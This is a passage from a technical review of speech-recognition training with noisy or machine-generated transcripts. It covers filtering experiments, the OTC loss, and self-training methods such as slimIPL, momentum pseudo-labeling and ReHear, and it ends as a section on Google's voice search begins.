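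Variety seems to matter as much as quantity. Radford and colleagues compared Whisper with a LibriSpeech-trained version of wav2vec 2.0, a network that first learns from audio alone. Both had a WER of 2.7% on LibriSpeech's clean test, but on 13 other tests wav2vec 2.0 averaged 29.3% and Whisper 12.8%. The gap was wide even on Common Voice, a collection of sentences read clearly by volunteers, where wav2vec 2.0 had a WER of 29.9% and Whisper 9.0%. Hundreds of thousands of hours of unchecked transcripts from many sources prepared a model for new recordings better than careful transcripts from one source did.

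Models trained on careful transcripts from several sources compete better with Whisper. In the tests by Ngo and colleagues, an NVIDIA recognizer trained on a mixture of standard research collections had an average error rate of 11.3% on the 14 short sets, lower than any Whisper model. Its training mixture included LibriSpeech and probably other collections in the test, which gave it an advantage. Radford and colleagues found that Whisper beat the best open NVIDIA model on all seven test sets of long recordings.

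### The margin that nobody measured

It is an inference that Whisper is more accurate than its training transcripts, because nobody has published an error rate for them. OpenAI has not released the transcripts, and Radford and colleagues describe their faults without counting them.

It is reasonable to assume that Whisper makes fewer errors than the web captions it was trained on. The captions that passed the automatic filters still included partial, misaligned and machine-made text. Professionally produced television captions were wrong on 12% to 16% of their words in the two older checks. Whisper's word error rate was 4.0% on TED talks and close to that of professional transcribers on the 25 recordings where OpenAI compared them. If the web captions were no better than television captions, Whisper makes far fewer errors on clear speech than they contain.

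How much more accurate Whisper is than its training captions remains unknown. The second round of filtering may have removed most of the bad sources, and some of the remaining captions were probably excellent, such as those written by paid professionals. Whisper could be much more accurate than the average caption without beating the best ones. Measuring the difference directly would require carefully retranscribing a random sample of the training clips, then scoring both the original captions and Whisper's output against the new transcripts. Outside researchers can't do this without the training data.

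### An open test of filtering

Ngo and colleagues, at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, rebuilt the process and released the list of recordings, the code and the finished models. They used Whisper's network design and collected three million hours of English audio with 17 million transcripts from the public internet. To measure each filter's effect, they trained the smallest model, with 39 million parameters, on differently filtered versions of the data. The WER is again an average over the 14 sets of short recordings.

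| Filter | Hours left | WER |
|---|---|---|
| Language check only | 2,010,447 | 37.2% |
| Remove transcripts in all capitals or all lower case | 1,367,506 | 32.4% |
| Remove transcripts with repeated lines | 1,207,676 | 22.7% |
| Remove repeated lines and all capitals | 1,139,722 | 21.9% |
| Remove repeated lines, all capitals and all lower case | 944,106 | 22.6% |
| Remove transcripts that disagree with a machine transcript | 908,923 | 20.7% |

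Removing transcripts with repeated lines discarded 40% of the hours and lowered the WER by 14.5 points. Repeated lines are a common flaw of machine-made captions and can misalign the text with the audio. A model trained on them may also learn to repeat itself, which would raise its WER by inserting many extra words, but Ngo and colleagues do not break the errors down by type.

Lower-case transcripts improved the model, although much of their text was presumably machine-made. After repeated lines and text in capitals had been removed, dropping the lower-case text as well cut the training data by nearly 200,000 hours and raised the word error rate from 21.9% to 22.6%.

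The filter in the last row, which Ngo and colleagues tested on its own, gave the lowest WER. It compares each uploaded transcript with a machine-made transcript of the same recording and measures their disagreement as a WER. It removes a whole transcript if the disagreement exceeds 50%, and a single segment if it exceeds 70%. These limits are loose enough to keep a transcript that differs from the machine's version on four words out of ten, so the filter mainly removes text that is unrelated to the audio or badly out of sync with it. This fits the argument about scattered mistakes, because a caption for the wrong half-minute of speech doesn't give the model mostly correct words to average over.

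The 16.5-point improvement belongs partly to the recognizer behind the filter, even though the OLMoASR model never trained on that recognizer's transcripts.

For the final models, Ngo and colleagues combined the filters for repeated lines, capitals and machine disagreement, which left one million hours of audio. They trained most of these models on a 440,000-hour sample.

| Parameters | OLMoASR, short | Whisper, short | OLMoASR, long | Whisper, long |
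|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39 million | 20.5% | 20.1% | 15.6% | 16.6% |
| 74 million | 16.6% | 16.9% | 12.9% | 13.2% |
| 244 million | 13.8% | 13.7% | 11.5% | 11.2% |
| 769 million | 12.8% | 12.4% | 11.0% | 10.5% |
| 1.55 billion | 12.6% | 12.2% | 11.5% | 10.4% |

The largest OLMoASR model in the table was trained on 680,000 hours of English. The Whisper model beside it is the first version of Whisper's largest model, which was trained on 680,000 hours in many languages. The two families perform about equally well at sizes up to 244 million parameters, and Whisper is somewhat better above that. Ngo and colleagues suggest the gap arises because they did not tune the training settings of their larger models well enough. Models trained on public web captions, cleaned with a few simple filters, come close to Whisper's accuracy, so that accuracy evidently doesn't depend on something undisclosed in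 OpenAI's data.

Two further comparisons separate the effect of the transcripts' source from that of their quantity. Ngo and colleagues trained the 244-million-parameter model on their web data and on the English part of OWSM, a mixture of academic speech collections, with the same total hours of training. On short recordings, the web data gave a lower WER at 113,000 and 226,000 hours, and the two WERs were within 0.2 points at 452,000. The web data had a clearer advantage on long recordings and on two difficult test sets that neither model had trained on. The filtered web data also did better, by up to 2.7 points, than YODAS, 190,000 hours of English YouTube audio with a mixture of human and automatic captions, at every size tested.

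Adding hours helped little by comparison. When Ngo and colleagues increased the filtered data from about 50,000 hours to a million while keeping the total amount of training the same, the 74-million-parameter model improved by only 2.1 points on short recordings and 0.6 on long ones. At this scale, developers can discard half of their transcripts with almost no loss of accuracy. Developers with only 7,000 hours probably can't, because in Whisper's scaling table, going from 6,811 hours to 3,405 added 11 points of WER.

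### Five thousand hours of classroom transcripts

Attia and colleagues studied mathematics lessons, using data closer to what most developers have, with a few thousand hours of audio and transcripts that share the same faults. They also had 13 hours of accurate transcripts and used ten of those hours for training. The table gives the WER without an added language model on classroom recordings that none of the models had trained on.

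| Training transcripts | WER |
|---|---|
| TED talks only | 55.8% |
| Weak classroom transcripts | 36.2% |
| Weak classroom transcripts, then 10 hours of TED talks | 25.6% |
| 10 accurate hours of classroom speech | 21.1% |
| Weak classroom transcripts, then the 10 accurate hours | 16.5% |

About 5,000 hours of weak transcripts were less useful for training than ten hours of accurate ones. The model trained only on the weak transcripts skipped whole passages, as the transcripts themselves did. In one example, it left out a teacher telling the class to clean up, go back to their seats and put nothing away, then resumed correctly at the number 54. Attia and colleagues listened to the missing passages and found nothing unusual about their tone or noise level. Errors of this kind don't average out, because transcripts throughout the collection left passages out.

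The weak transcripts had nevertheless taught the model a lot. Training on them and then on ten hours of accurate transcripts gave a WER of 16.5%, against 21.1% without the weak transcripts. Using ten hours of TED talks for the second step also lowered the weak model's WER by over ten points, even though the talks contain no classroom speech and a model trained on them alone gets more than half of the classroom words wrong. The talks could teach the model little about how children and teachers sound, so much of the improvement probably came from correcting its habit of skipping words.

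Attia and colleagues saw the same effect with their damaged TED transcripts. After training on a set in which every word was misspelled or missing, the model had a WER of 80.36%. Further training on ten minutes of accurate transcripts lowered the WER to 43.90%, or 24.49% with a language model. A model trained on only those ten minutes never learned to produce any text.

Checked transcripts were thus essential in the classroom, but OpenAI trained Whisper without any. The most likely reason for the difference is that Whisper's captions came from many sources with different habits, so when one captioner shortened a sentence, others transcribed similar sentences in full.

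### Training methods that tolerate wrong words

Filtering usually removes a whole clip even if only a few of its words are wrong. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2023) report in *Learning from Flawed Data* that such filtering cut one collection of European Parliament speeches from 4,900 hours to 1,300. They propose keeping such clips and changing the training loss so that the model can ignore the parts of a transcript that don't fit the audio.

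Omni-temporal classification (OTC) extends CTC, which adds up the probabilities of all the paths that collapse to the transcript. In ordinary CTC, every path has to include every word of the transcript, even the wrong ones. OTC adds a wildcard symbol, ★, in two places. A detour around each word lets ★ replace a word that is wrong or was never spoken, and a loop between words lets ★ absorb speech that the transcript leaves out.

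In an example from Gao and colleagues, the speaker says "have a nice day" and the transcript has "a very good day". The best path is "★ a ★ ★ day". The first ★ covers the missing "have", the second replaces the extra "very", and the third replaces "good", so the model doesn't learn to transcribe "nice" as "good".

The model should use the wildcard only where the transcript really is wrong. At each step, the probability of ★ is therefore the average over all V ordinary tokens:

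P(★ at step t) = (1/V) × Σ over tokens P(token at step t)

With the 200 tokens used here, the probability of ★ cannot exceed 0.5%. If the transcript is right and the model gives its token a probability of 90%, the path through that token counts for far more than the path through ★. The path through ★ dominates if the transcript is wrong and its token has a probability of 0.01%.

An untrained model can't yet tell these cases apart, so each use of ★ carries a penalty. In pass i through the data, the penalty is β × τ^i, where β is the high starting penalty and τ is slightly below 1. The model relies on the transcripts at first and can depart from them more freely as the penalty shrinks.

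Gao and colleagues tested OTC on 100 hours of audiobooks, with artificial errors added to the transcripts. With correct transcripts, both OTC and CTC had a word error rate of 7.8%. OTC's rate rose to 15.4% when half of the words were missing, and to about the same level when half were replaced. Inserting extra words at a rate of 50% raised it only to 8.1%. Ordinary CTC failed completely at the highest error rates, while OTC still produced usable models with 70% errors.

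The label error rate is known here, so we can calculate how far the model exceeds its transcripts. The model trained with half of the words missing has a WER of 15.4%. If we treat the transcripts' 50% error rate as the teacher's WER, this model has recovered (50 − 15.4) / (50 − 7.8), or 82%, of the gap between 50% and 7.8%.

A second experiment used real misalignment. LibriSpeech is a cleaned selection from LibriVox, a library of audiobooks recorded by volunteers. Gao and colleagues took the original chapters, removed the silences, cut the audio into 60-second pieces and divided the text evenly among them. Since people don't read at a constant speed, the text didn't line up with the audio. In one chapter that they aligned by hand, the text assigned to each piece had an error rate between 20% and 80%.

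After training on 960 hours of this material, ordinary CTC had learned nothing and had a WER of 99.6% on LibriSpeech's clean test, while OTC had a WER of 6.1%. The OTC recognizer was far more accurate than its transcripts, although their error rate was measured for only one chapter. The errors were also of a convenient kind, since the missing words were often in the neighboring piece. Training failed with pieces of 15 or 30 seconds, where a timing error of a few seconds spoils a larger share of the text.

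The cleaned version of the same audiobooks still gave a much better result, 3.3%. On the harder LibriSpeech test, OTC gave 12.5% and the cleaned data gave 8.2%. Bataev (2025) concludes from this gap in *RNN-Transducer-based Losses for Speech Recognition on Noisy Targets* that the best performance still requires careful filtering.

Bataev also explains that the approach is harder to apply to transducers because, during training, a transducer's second network receives the transcript so far as input. A wrong word is therefore both a bad target and bad context for the words that follow. Decoders like Whisper's receive the earlier text in the same way. Gao, Liao and colleagues (2025) have since adapted the method to transducers in *WST*. They report that it largely maintains performance with transcript error rates of up to 70% and outperforms OTC.

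These methods matter most to developers with a few hundred or a few thousand hours of training data. According to the 2023 OTC paper, transcript errors may do less damage at Whisper's scale, where there is enough data for scattered mistakes to average out under an ordinary loss.

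## Can a recognizer improve by training on its own output?

A recognizer can improve a great deal by training on its own output. Starting with 100 hours of transcribed audiobooks and 860 hours of untranscribed ones, some systems have cut their errors on difficult recordings by more than half. They improve because the teacher model's labels are slightly better than the first guess of the student model trained on them, or because the student trains on worse audio than the teacher had. If neither is true, the extra audio adds nothing, and repeated rounds can do harm.

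### Why copying should teach nothing

Suppose a model gives "kitchen" a probability of 60% for some sound and "chicken" 40%, and labels many such clips by drawing words at random in those proportions. Its probabilities then already equal the shares of each word among the labels, which is where training loss is smallest. The same holds for whole transcripts. The gradient is the adjustment that training makes to the network's parameters, and its average over the model's own labels is

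Σ over transcripts [ P(text | audio) × gradient of log P(text | audio) ] = gradient of Σ P(text | audio) = gradient of 1 = 0

In practice, developers use the most probable transcript as the label. If the model gives "kitchen" a probability of 60%, training pushes that toward 100%, whether or not the word is right. The model would have written "kitchen" anyway, so its transcript of that clip stays the same. Because the model uses the same parameters for every recording, its output may change on other clips, but there is no strong reason to expect those changes to be corrections.

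### Iterative pseudo-labeling

Xu, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2020), in *Iterative Pseudo-Labeling for Speech Recognition*, describe a loop that avoids this deadlock:

1. Train a recognizer on the labeled recordings.
2. Draw a sample of the unlabeled recordings and transcribe it with the current recognizer and an external language model.
3. Continue training the same recognizer on the labeled recordings and the new pseudo-labels, with distorted audio.
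4. Return to step 2 until the error rate stops falling.

The loss has a part for each kind of data:

loss = − average of log P(transcript | distorted labeled audio) − λ × average of log P(pseudo-label | distorted unlabeled audio)

Here λ sets the weight of the unlabeled data. The pseudo-label is the text that maximizes

log P(text | audio) + α × log P(text | language model) + β × length of text

where α sets the influence of the language model and β offsets the preference for short transcripts. The language model has learned from books which words tend to follow which, so it can change "chicken table" to "kitchen table" when the recognizer's own probabilities are close. The label then differs from the recognizer's first guess, and there is something to learn.

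The teacher transcribes intact audio, while the student trains on a copy distorted by SpecAugment, which blanks out random frequency bands and stretches of time in the spectrogram. If the blank covers half of "kitchen", the student has to work out the word from the remaining sound and the words around it. This also helps it recognize words covered by a cough or a slammed door, so the model labels those recordings better in the next round.

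Xu and colleagues tested a language model and distortion with 100 labeled and 360 unlabeled hours of LibriSpeech. With both, the WER dropped sharply when they added the unlabeled audio, and it kept falling. Removing either one noticeably reduced the improvement. With neither, the unlabeled audio did not help, as expected from the argument about gradients.

They also compared their loop with a slower procedure that labels all the audio and trains a new network from scratch in each round. The WERs below are for LibriSpeech's harder development set (recordings that researchers use for tuning), with no language model at test time.

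| Labeled hours | Unlabeled hours | Labels only | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Iterative loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 860 | 27.8% | 17.1% | 15.8% | 15.1% | 10.7% |
| 100 | about 55,000 | 27.8% | 16.3% | 12.9% | 11.0% | 7.9% |
| 960 | 54,000 | 7.3% | 5.0% | 4.7% | 4.6% | 4.1% |

Retraining from scratch yields most of its gain in the first round. The loop updates its labels up to 80 times and improves the model much more. With 860 unlabeled hours, it closes about 83% of the gap between the model trained on 100 labeled hours and the one trained on correct labels for all 960. This figure is approximate because the two models use different sets of word pieces. With 55,000 unlabeled hours, the model that started from 100 labeled hours comes within 0.6 points of the one that had 960 labeled hours.

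The gains from repeating this loop eventually stop. Xu and colleagues labeled the audio with a fully converged model, then trained a new network from scratch on those labels. The new network did about as well as the model that produced the labels, with error rates of 8.87% against 8.83% in one comparison and 25.62% against 25.69% in another.

Some of the gain comes from the books used to train the language model, so the recognizer isn't learning only from its own output. Xu and colleagues showed this by training language models on two collections of about 2.1 billion words from Project Gutenberg, a library of free electronic books. One collection included books that the LibriSpeech speakers read aloud in the unlabeled recordings, so it contained text that the recognizer had to transcribe. The other left those books out. With 860 unlabeled hours, the WER was 10.2% with the overlapping books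 and 10.8% without them. Experiments that don't remove this overlap overstate what self-training can do.

### Noisy student training

*Improved Noisy Student Training for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes Google's version of self-training, which centers on giving the teacher cleaner audio than the student. Each generation is a new network. The previous network transcribes clean audio with help from a language model, and the new one learns those transcripts from heavily distorted versions of the same audio.

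Park and colleagues also filter the labels by the teacher's confidence, adjusted for transcript length. They filter strictly at first and relax the threshold as the teacher improves, until the last generation trains on everything. They increase the distortion at the same time. Starting with strong distortion does not work as well. In a test at generation 2, masks of up to 100 spectrogram frames gave a WER of 9.2% on clean development recordings, versus 5.6% for masks of up to 60. By generation 4, with more data, the 100-frame masks were among the best.

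With 100 labeled and 860 unlabeled hours, six generations (counting the starting model as generation 0) gave these results on LibriSpeech's two tests.

| Model | WER, clean test | WER, harder test |
|---|---|---|
| Generation 0, labels only | 5.5% | 16.9% |
| Generation 4 | 4.5% | 9.5% |
| Generation 4 with a language model | 4.2% | 8.6% |

Performance peaked at generation 4. By then the confidence score had also begun to fail in one respect. The generation-4 model produced an empty transcript for a long recording and gave it a high score.

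Errors fell by 44% on the harder test but only 18% on the clean one. The 100 labeled hours are all clean recordings, while 500 of the 860 unlabeled hours are harder ones. A good part of the improvement therefore probably comes from adapting to kinds of speakers and recordings that the labeled data lacked. Two other experiments, slimIPL and momentum pseudo-labeling, have the same design and show the same pattern.

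Self-training helps less when the starting model is already very good. Using all 960 hours of LibriSpeech as labeled data and 60,000 hours of other audiobooks as unlabeled data, Park and colleagues reduced the WER from 1.9% to 1.7% on the clean test and from 4.1% to 3.4% on the harder one. They used a wider network in each new generation, so self-training may not account for all of the improvement. Filtering no longer helped, because the unfiltered transcripts were wrong on only about 3% of the words.

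### Doing without the language model

A recognizer can improve by training on its own output even without an external language model. *SlimIPL* (Likhomanenko, Xu and colleagues, 2020) creates labels by taking a CTC model's most probable symbol at each step. It drops the language model because labeling with one is slow and recognizers tend to overfit to its text.

slimIPL has no separate rounds. It keeps a cache of recordings with labels from earlier versions of the model, trains on batches from the cache, and now and then replaces a batch with newly labeled audio. The student therefore learns from a mixture of its recent predecessors. The teacher transcribes intact audio, and the student trains on a masked copy.

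The table compares the result with that of a model of the same design trained on correct labels for all 960 hours. The comparison figure comes from a later paper by Likhomanenko's group. The last column is the performance gap recovered (PGR).

| Labeled hours | Test | Labels only | slimIPL | 960 labeled hours | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Clean | 6.2% | 3.8% | 2.7% | 69% |
| 100 | Harder | 16.8% | 7.5% | 6.8% | 93% |
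| 10 | Clean | 32.6% | 11.4% | 2.7% | 71% |
| 10 | Harder | 52.4% | 14.7% | 6.8% | 83% |

With 100 labeled hours, these WERs are lower than those of Xu and colleagues' loop, which used a language model to improve its labels. But the two systems use different networks, and slimIPL's network was already much better before self-training began.

How good the first teacher must be depends on the amount of labeled data. With 100 labeled hours, Likhomanenko and colleagues could start relabeling when the model's word error rate on the harder development set was still 80%, and the final rate was 7.8%. With only 10 labeled hours, the model's accuracy when relabeling began mattered a great deal.

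| WER when relabeling began | Final WER |
|---|---|
| 91% | 56.8% |
| 73% | 26.5% |
| 60% | 14.0% |
| 55% | 13.7% |

The method also works on telephone conversations. With 300 labeled and 2,000 unlabeled hours, slimIPL lowered the WER on a development set from 17.5% to 11.8%, slightly better than the 12.0% of a similar model trained with labels for both collections. On the Switchboard test, it did worse than that model, at 7.9% against 6.9%.

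### A running average as the teacher

Higuchi, Moritz and colleagues (2021), in *Momentum Pseudo-Labeling for Semi-Supervised Speech Recognition*, use two copies of the network. The student trains in the usual way. The teacher doesn't train at all, and after each update its parameters become

teacher = α × teacher + (1 − α) × student

With α at 0.99977, the teacher changes very slowly. Higuchi and colleagues chose this value so that the original model would still make up half of the teacher after one pass through the data, or about 3,000 updates.

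Averaging makes the teacher more accurate than the student at any given moment, because each version of the student has some chance errors that its neighbors don't share. In one experiment, the averaged model had a WER of 22.7% on the harder development set and the current student 24.0%. The student thus always has a somewhat better model to copy, although that model consists entirely of its own past. (Averaging the student's ten best saved versions at the end removed the difference.)

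All the experiments began with the same 100 hours of labeled audiobook recordings. Higuchi and colleagues compared their method with four rounds of ordinary relabeling and gave both the same number of passes through the data.

| Unlabeled audio | Labels only | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Momentum | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 360 hours of audiobooks | 32.4% | 27.3% | 25.5% | 24.6% | 24.2% | 22.6% | 20.3% |
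| 860 hours of audiobooks | 32.4% | 25.6% | 23.2% | 21.9% | 20.7% | 18.1% | 14.6% |
| 450 hours of TED talks | 33.2% | 26.3% | 23.5% | 22.2% | 21.3% | 17.6% | 12.8% |

The audiobook results are for LibriSpeech's harder test, and the last row is for TED talks. Ordinary relabeling was still improving after four rounds, though each round helped less than the one before. Momentum pseudo-labeling recovered about 80% of the gap on the audiobooks and 76% on the TED talks, a kind of speech for which the model had no human transcripts.

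Distortion again made a large difference. Without SpecAugment, training on 360 unlabeled hours recovered 48% of the gap on the harder test, down from 81%, and 40% on the clean one, down from 64%.

To test whether the improvement came mostly from the labeled recordings, which remain in the training mixture, Higuchi and colleagues continued training on unlabeled audio alone. The model still improved, though the result depended more on how quickly the teacher model changed.

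The more recent *Align-Consistency* (Huang and Wang, 2026) gets better labels by having the model revise its own transcript. A CTC layer produces a draft, and a decoder revises it twice using the whole draft and the audio. The revised text becomes the pseudo-label. The student receives two differently masked copies of each recording, and the loss also penalizes disagreement between its predictions for the two copies.

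Huang and Wang started with a model trained on 100 labeled hours and used LibriSpeech's 960 hours as unlabeled audio for self-training. This lowered the word error rate from 10.0% to 4.3% on the clean test and from 22.9% to 9.6% on the harder one. Another 6,000 unlabeled hours lowered the rates only slightly further, to 3.8% and 9.1%. Their model trained on 960 labeled hours had error rates of 3.3% and 7.4%, which self-training on 6,000 further hours reduced to 2.5% and 5.7%. They used no external language model at any stage.

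### Collapse

A recognizer trained on its own output can reach a perfect score on unlabeled recordings by writing nothing, because the pseudo-labels are then empty and it can reproduce them without error. The labeled recordings should prevent this, but a large network can memorize them and still write nothing for the unlabeled ones.

Collapse is most likely when the model relabels the audio after every update. Likhomanenko and colleagues found that training without the cache was unstable and failed with 10 labeled hours, but a cache of at least ten batches prevented this. Higuchi and colleagues saw the same problem when they set α to zero, which made the teacher identical to the student, particularly when the unlabeled speech differed in kind from the labeled speech. A delay between the student and its teacher gives training on labeled data time to correct a drift toward silence before it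 affects the teacher's labels.

Real silence can start the drift too. The telephone recordings in the slimIPL experiment included clips with no speech, for which an empty transcript is correct. But the model began to write empty transcripts for other clips as well, and training slowly went wrong near the end. Removing the silent clips solved the problem.

Repetition is the other common form of degenerate output, especially from decoders that generate one token at a time. These decoders are unstable enough that Xu and colleagues produced their labels with CTC models instead. Other developers filter out repetitive transcripts afterward by discarding those in which too few of the tokens are distinct.

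Soft labels make collapse more likely. A hard label is a single transcript, while a soft label gives the teacher's probability for each option, such as 60% "kitchen" and 40% "chicken". In *Continuous Soft Pseudo-Labeling in ASR* (2022), Likhomanenko, Collobert and colleagues expected soft labels to improve slimIPL because these labels hold more information and many developers use them in distillation. But with the usual settings, training diverged. The probability of the blank symbol rose at every step of the audio until the model produced nothing else. In one very long run, the loss on unlabeled audio reached exactly zero while the model transcribed its labeled training clips almost perfectly.

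The researchers suggest that training on soft labels compares teacher and student separately at each moment of audio, so both can drift toward blanks together in small steps. With a hard label, the CTC loss scores the complete transcript, so the model has to keep producing the whole sequence. They found support for this hypothesis when they trained with hard labels, as the symbols at individual moments jumped around a good deal while the transcripts changed smoothly.

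With 100 hours of labeled speech, a cache ten times as large made training on soft labels stable, but the model was less accurate than with hard labels. Its word error rates on the two tests were 4.8% and 9.5%, compared with 3.9% and 8.2% for hard labels. Mixing in some hard labels lowered the rates to 4.2% and 8.7%. With 10 hours of labeled speech, soft labels alone did not work.

Soft labels did not destabilize training when the teacher stayed fixed. In a conventional two-round experiment, the word error rate on the harder development set fell from 18% to about 14%, then to about 13%. The instability therefore seems to come from combining soft labels with constant relabeling, so distillation from a fixed teacher should avoid it.

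*Continuous Pseudo-Labeling from the Start* (Berrebbi, Collobert and colleagues, 2022) used pseudo-labels from the first update, when they are more than 90% wrong. Berrebbi and colleagues had found that a longer initial phase on 10 labeled hours could make the final model worse. When that phase grew from 10,000 to 40,000 updates, the WER on clean development recordings rose from 14.3% to 22.9%. The slimIPL experiments had shown the opposite with a different 10-hour selection. Berrebbi and colleagues suspect that the model overfits to so little data.

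Two changes kept their training stable. First, they drew symbols at random from the model's probabilities instead of always taking the most probable one, so a model that had begun to favor blanks still received some labels containing words. They used a lot of randomness at first and little later. Second, they compared each cached label with the one the current model would produce. The more the two labels differed, the more likely the recording was to be replaced with a new one. This comparison needs no correct transcripts, and the difference tracked the labels' true error rate.

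Compared with the paper's own version of slimIPL, these changes lowered the WER with 10 labeled hours from 9.9% to 8.5% on the clean test and from 15.7% to 13.6% on the harder one. On French recordings with 10 labeled hours, the WER fell from 31.1% to 26.0%. With 100 labeled hours, the changes made no useful difference in either language.

### Confirmation bias

A loop can also fail while producing normal text. If the model writes "chicken" for "kitchen" in a certain accent, "chicken" becomes the label, training makes the model more confident in it, and the next round produces the same label. Researchers call this confirmation bias. Filtering by confidence doesn't help much because the model is confident about these mistakes. *Pseudo2Real* (2025) notes that moving-average teachers also pass on recurring mistakes. Averaging removes only errors that vary between versions of the model.

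*ReHear* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured the damage with Whisper large-v3. It compared further training on labeled recordings alone with a plain loop that also used Whisper's own transcripts of unlabeled recordings. The last column shows the paper's own method, in which a second model corrects the transcripts.

| Test | Labeled / unlabeled hours | Labels only | Plain loop | Filtered loop | ReHear |
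|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings calls (Earnings-21) | 11 / 19 | 6.8% | 8.0% | 7.6% | 6.3% |
| Earnings calls, many accents (Earnings-22) | 22 / 64 | 12.5% | 14.0% | 13.6% | 12.0% |
| Earnings calls (SPGISpeech) | 19 / 58 | 2.4% | 2.8% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Meetings (AMI) | 16 / 61 | 9.7% | 16.5% | 11.0% | 9.5% |

Simply training the recognizer on its own output gave worse results on all four tests than ignoring the unlabeled audio. Strict rules for confidence, speaking rate and repetitive text recovered most of the loss on meetings, but the model still did worse than with labeled audio alone.

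These experiments differed from the LibriSpeech ones in ways that may explain the seemingly opposite results. Whisper large-v3 had already learned from a huge amount of speech, so it had little to learn from a few dozen hours of unlabeled audio. Liu and colleagues' plain loop also used Whisper's raw guesses, and their description mentions neither an external language model for the labels nor distortion of the audio. Xu and colleagues had found that unlabeled audio doesn't help without those two techniques.

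Another remedy for copied mistakes is to change how the student uses the label. Kumar, Labrak and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Labels as Rewards, Not Targets*, have the student write four transcripts of each recording, drawn at random from its own probabilities. They score each one by its WER against the pseudo-label:

reward = 1 − WER(student's transcript, pseudo-label)

advantage = (reward − average reward of the four) / standard deviation of the four rewards

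Training makes transcripts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Suppose the label wrongly has "chicken" and all four transcripts have "kitchen". All four receive the same penalty, the subtraction cancels it, and the mistake has no effect. The mistake can do harm only if the student sometimes outputs "chicken".

The labels in this experiment come from separate Whisper models, so it is not strictly self-training, although the student does learn from text it generated. The experiment uses 54 hours of telephone calls to banks, and the student starts with a WER of 66.4%.

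| Source of labels | WER of the labels | Student copies labels | Labels as rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper tiny | 26.4% | 32.1% | 14.1% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 14.6% | 17.2% | 12.2% |
| Human transcripts | – | 10.3% | 10.8% |

In both cases, the student trained to copy its labels is less accurate than those labels, while the student trained with rewards is more accurate than its labels. Label errors are measured on the training calls, and student errors on new calls. The advantage of rewards disappears when the students train on human transcripts, so it comes from resistance to wrong labels. Training a student to copy first and then with rewards loses much of this advantage, because by then the student makes the teacher's mistakes itself.

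The method needs a student that already produces the right kind of text at least some of the time. Kumar and colleagues' English-trained student wrote everything in Latin letters, so they could not apply the method directly to Hindi or Hebrew and had to begin with ordinary copying.

### Correcting the labels between rounds

Large language models have made it practical to repair pseudo-labels before the student trains on them. *LESS* (Ding and Qian, 2025) applies this to Whisper large-v3 in Mandarin, with 180 labeled hours of read speech and 1,590 unlabeled hours from YouTube. In each round, the current model transcribes the YouTube audio, and a language model corrects the text without access to the audio. Ding and Qian discard a clip if the correction changes more than about 10% of the transcript, then train on the remaining clips and the labeled data.

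| Training | WER on meetings |
|---|---|
| Labeled speech only | 17.7% |
| One round, no language model | 15.9% |
| One round with LESS | 15.0% |
| Two rounds with LESS | 14.2% |
| Three rounds with LESS | 13.9% |

One round of ordinary pseudo-labels, with no outside model, produced 1.8 points of the 3.8-point improvement. The language model and the filter added 0.9 points in that round. Later rounds added the last 1.1 points, but Ding and Qian did not run them without the language model, so we don't know how much of that gain came from the loop and how much from the corrections. On two tests closer to the labeled speech, the WER barely changed.

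The corrections themselves may not account for even the 0.9 points. When Ding and Qian used the same language model's corrections without the filter, the WER was 16.2%, worse than with no corrections. A better prompt lowered it to 15.8%, and only the filter lowered it to 15.0%. The filter keeps clips that the language model barely changed, so the language model may have helped more by identifying bad transcripts than by correcting them.

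ReHear corrects a recognizer's transcripts with a language model that takes both the audio and the text as input, so it doesn't have to rely on context alone. Liu and colleagues start with Voxtral Mini, which has about three billion parameters. In each round, Whisper transcribes both the labeled and the unlabeled recordings. Voxtral trains on the labeled ones, learning to turn Whisper's output into the correct transcript, and then corrects Whisper's transcripts of the unlabeled ones. Whisper then trains on the human transcripts and the corrected ones. After training, developers can discard Voxtral, so the finished recognizer is no larger or slower than before.

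On Earnings-21, training on labeled data alone gave a WER of 6.8%, and the plain loop raised it to 8.0%. ReHear, whose corrector uses the audio as well as the text, reached 6.3%. When Liu and colleagues gave the corrector only the text, the WER was 7.7%, so the loop improved on labeled data alone only when the corrector had the audio.

The repeated rounds contributed very little. The table follows the WER on Earnings-21 in a separate run with constant training settings.

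| Round | WER, test | WER, unlabeled recordings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (original Whisper) | 9.0% | 11.0% |
| 1 | 6.5% | 8.1% |
| 2 | 6.4% | 7.9% |
| 3 | 6.5% | 8.1% |
| 4 | 6.8% | 8.3% |
| 5 | 6.8% | 8.3% |

The model got worse after the second round. Training more gently in each successive round slowed the decline but did not produce further gains. *Iterative Self-Learning for Expressive Text-to-Speech Synthesis* (2026), which applies a similar loop to generating speech, cites a general reason for stopping early: networks tend to learn simple patterns first and memorize noise later.

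In ReHear, then, the improvement over labeled data alone comes from the outside model, Voxtral. The improvement is modest, between 0.05 and 0.5 points on the four tests. On Earnings-21, most of the drop from the original Whisper's 9.0% WER came from 11 hours of human transcripts. Voxtral is itself a capable speech model, and the published comparisons don't include its WER when it transcribes the recordings alone. Whisper may just be learning from a better recognizer, as the student in Google's voice-search experiments learned from a larger teacher.

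The evidence that a recognizer can improve by training on its own output alone comes from slimIPL, momentum pseudo-labeling and Align-Consistency. With 100 labeled hours and no outside model, these methods closed between about 55% and 93% of the gap to training on correct labels. Their starting models were weak, and they had several times more unlabeled than labeled audio, most of it from the same audiobook library as the tests. A developer who starts with a model like Whisper and a few dozen hours of new recordings has much less to gain from the model's own transcripts.

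## When do machine labels train better models than human labels?

Machine labels train a better model when the recognizer that produces them is more accurate than the existing transcripts, or at least more consistent. Google reported such a case for voice search in 2022. Developers also train several of today's large recognizers mostly on machine labels, though they usually finish training on a much smaller set of better transcripts. Direct comparisons of the two kinds of label are rare, so most of the evidence comes from finished models that differ in several other ways.

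### Google's voice search experiment

Hwang and colleagues started with about 575,000 hours of transcribed English recordings. They call the transcripts human labels, but transcribers had produced them for only 133,000 hours: 27,000 of voice search, 26,000 of longer, more conversational speech and 80,000 of various dialects. The other 440,000 hours had YouTube captions that had passed a confidence filter.

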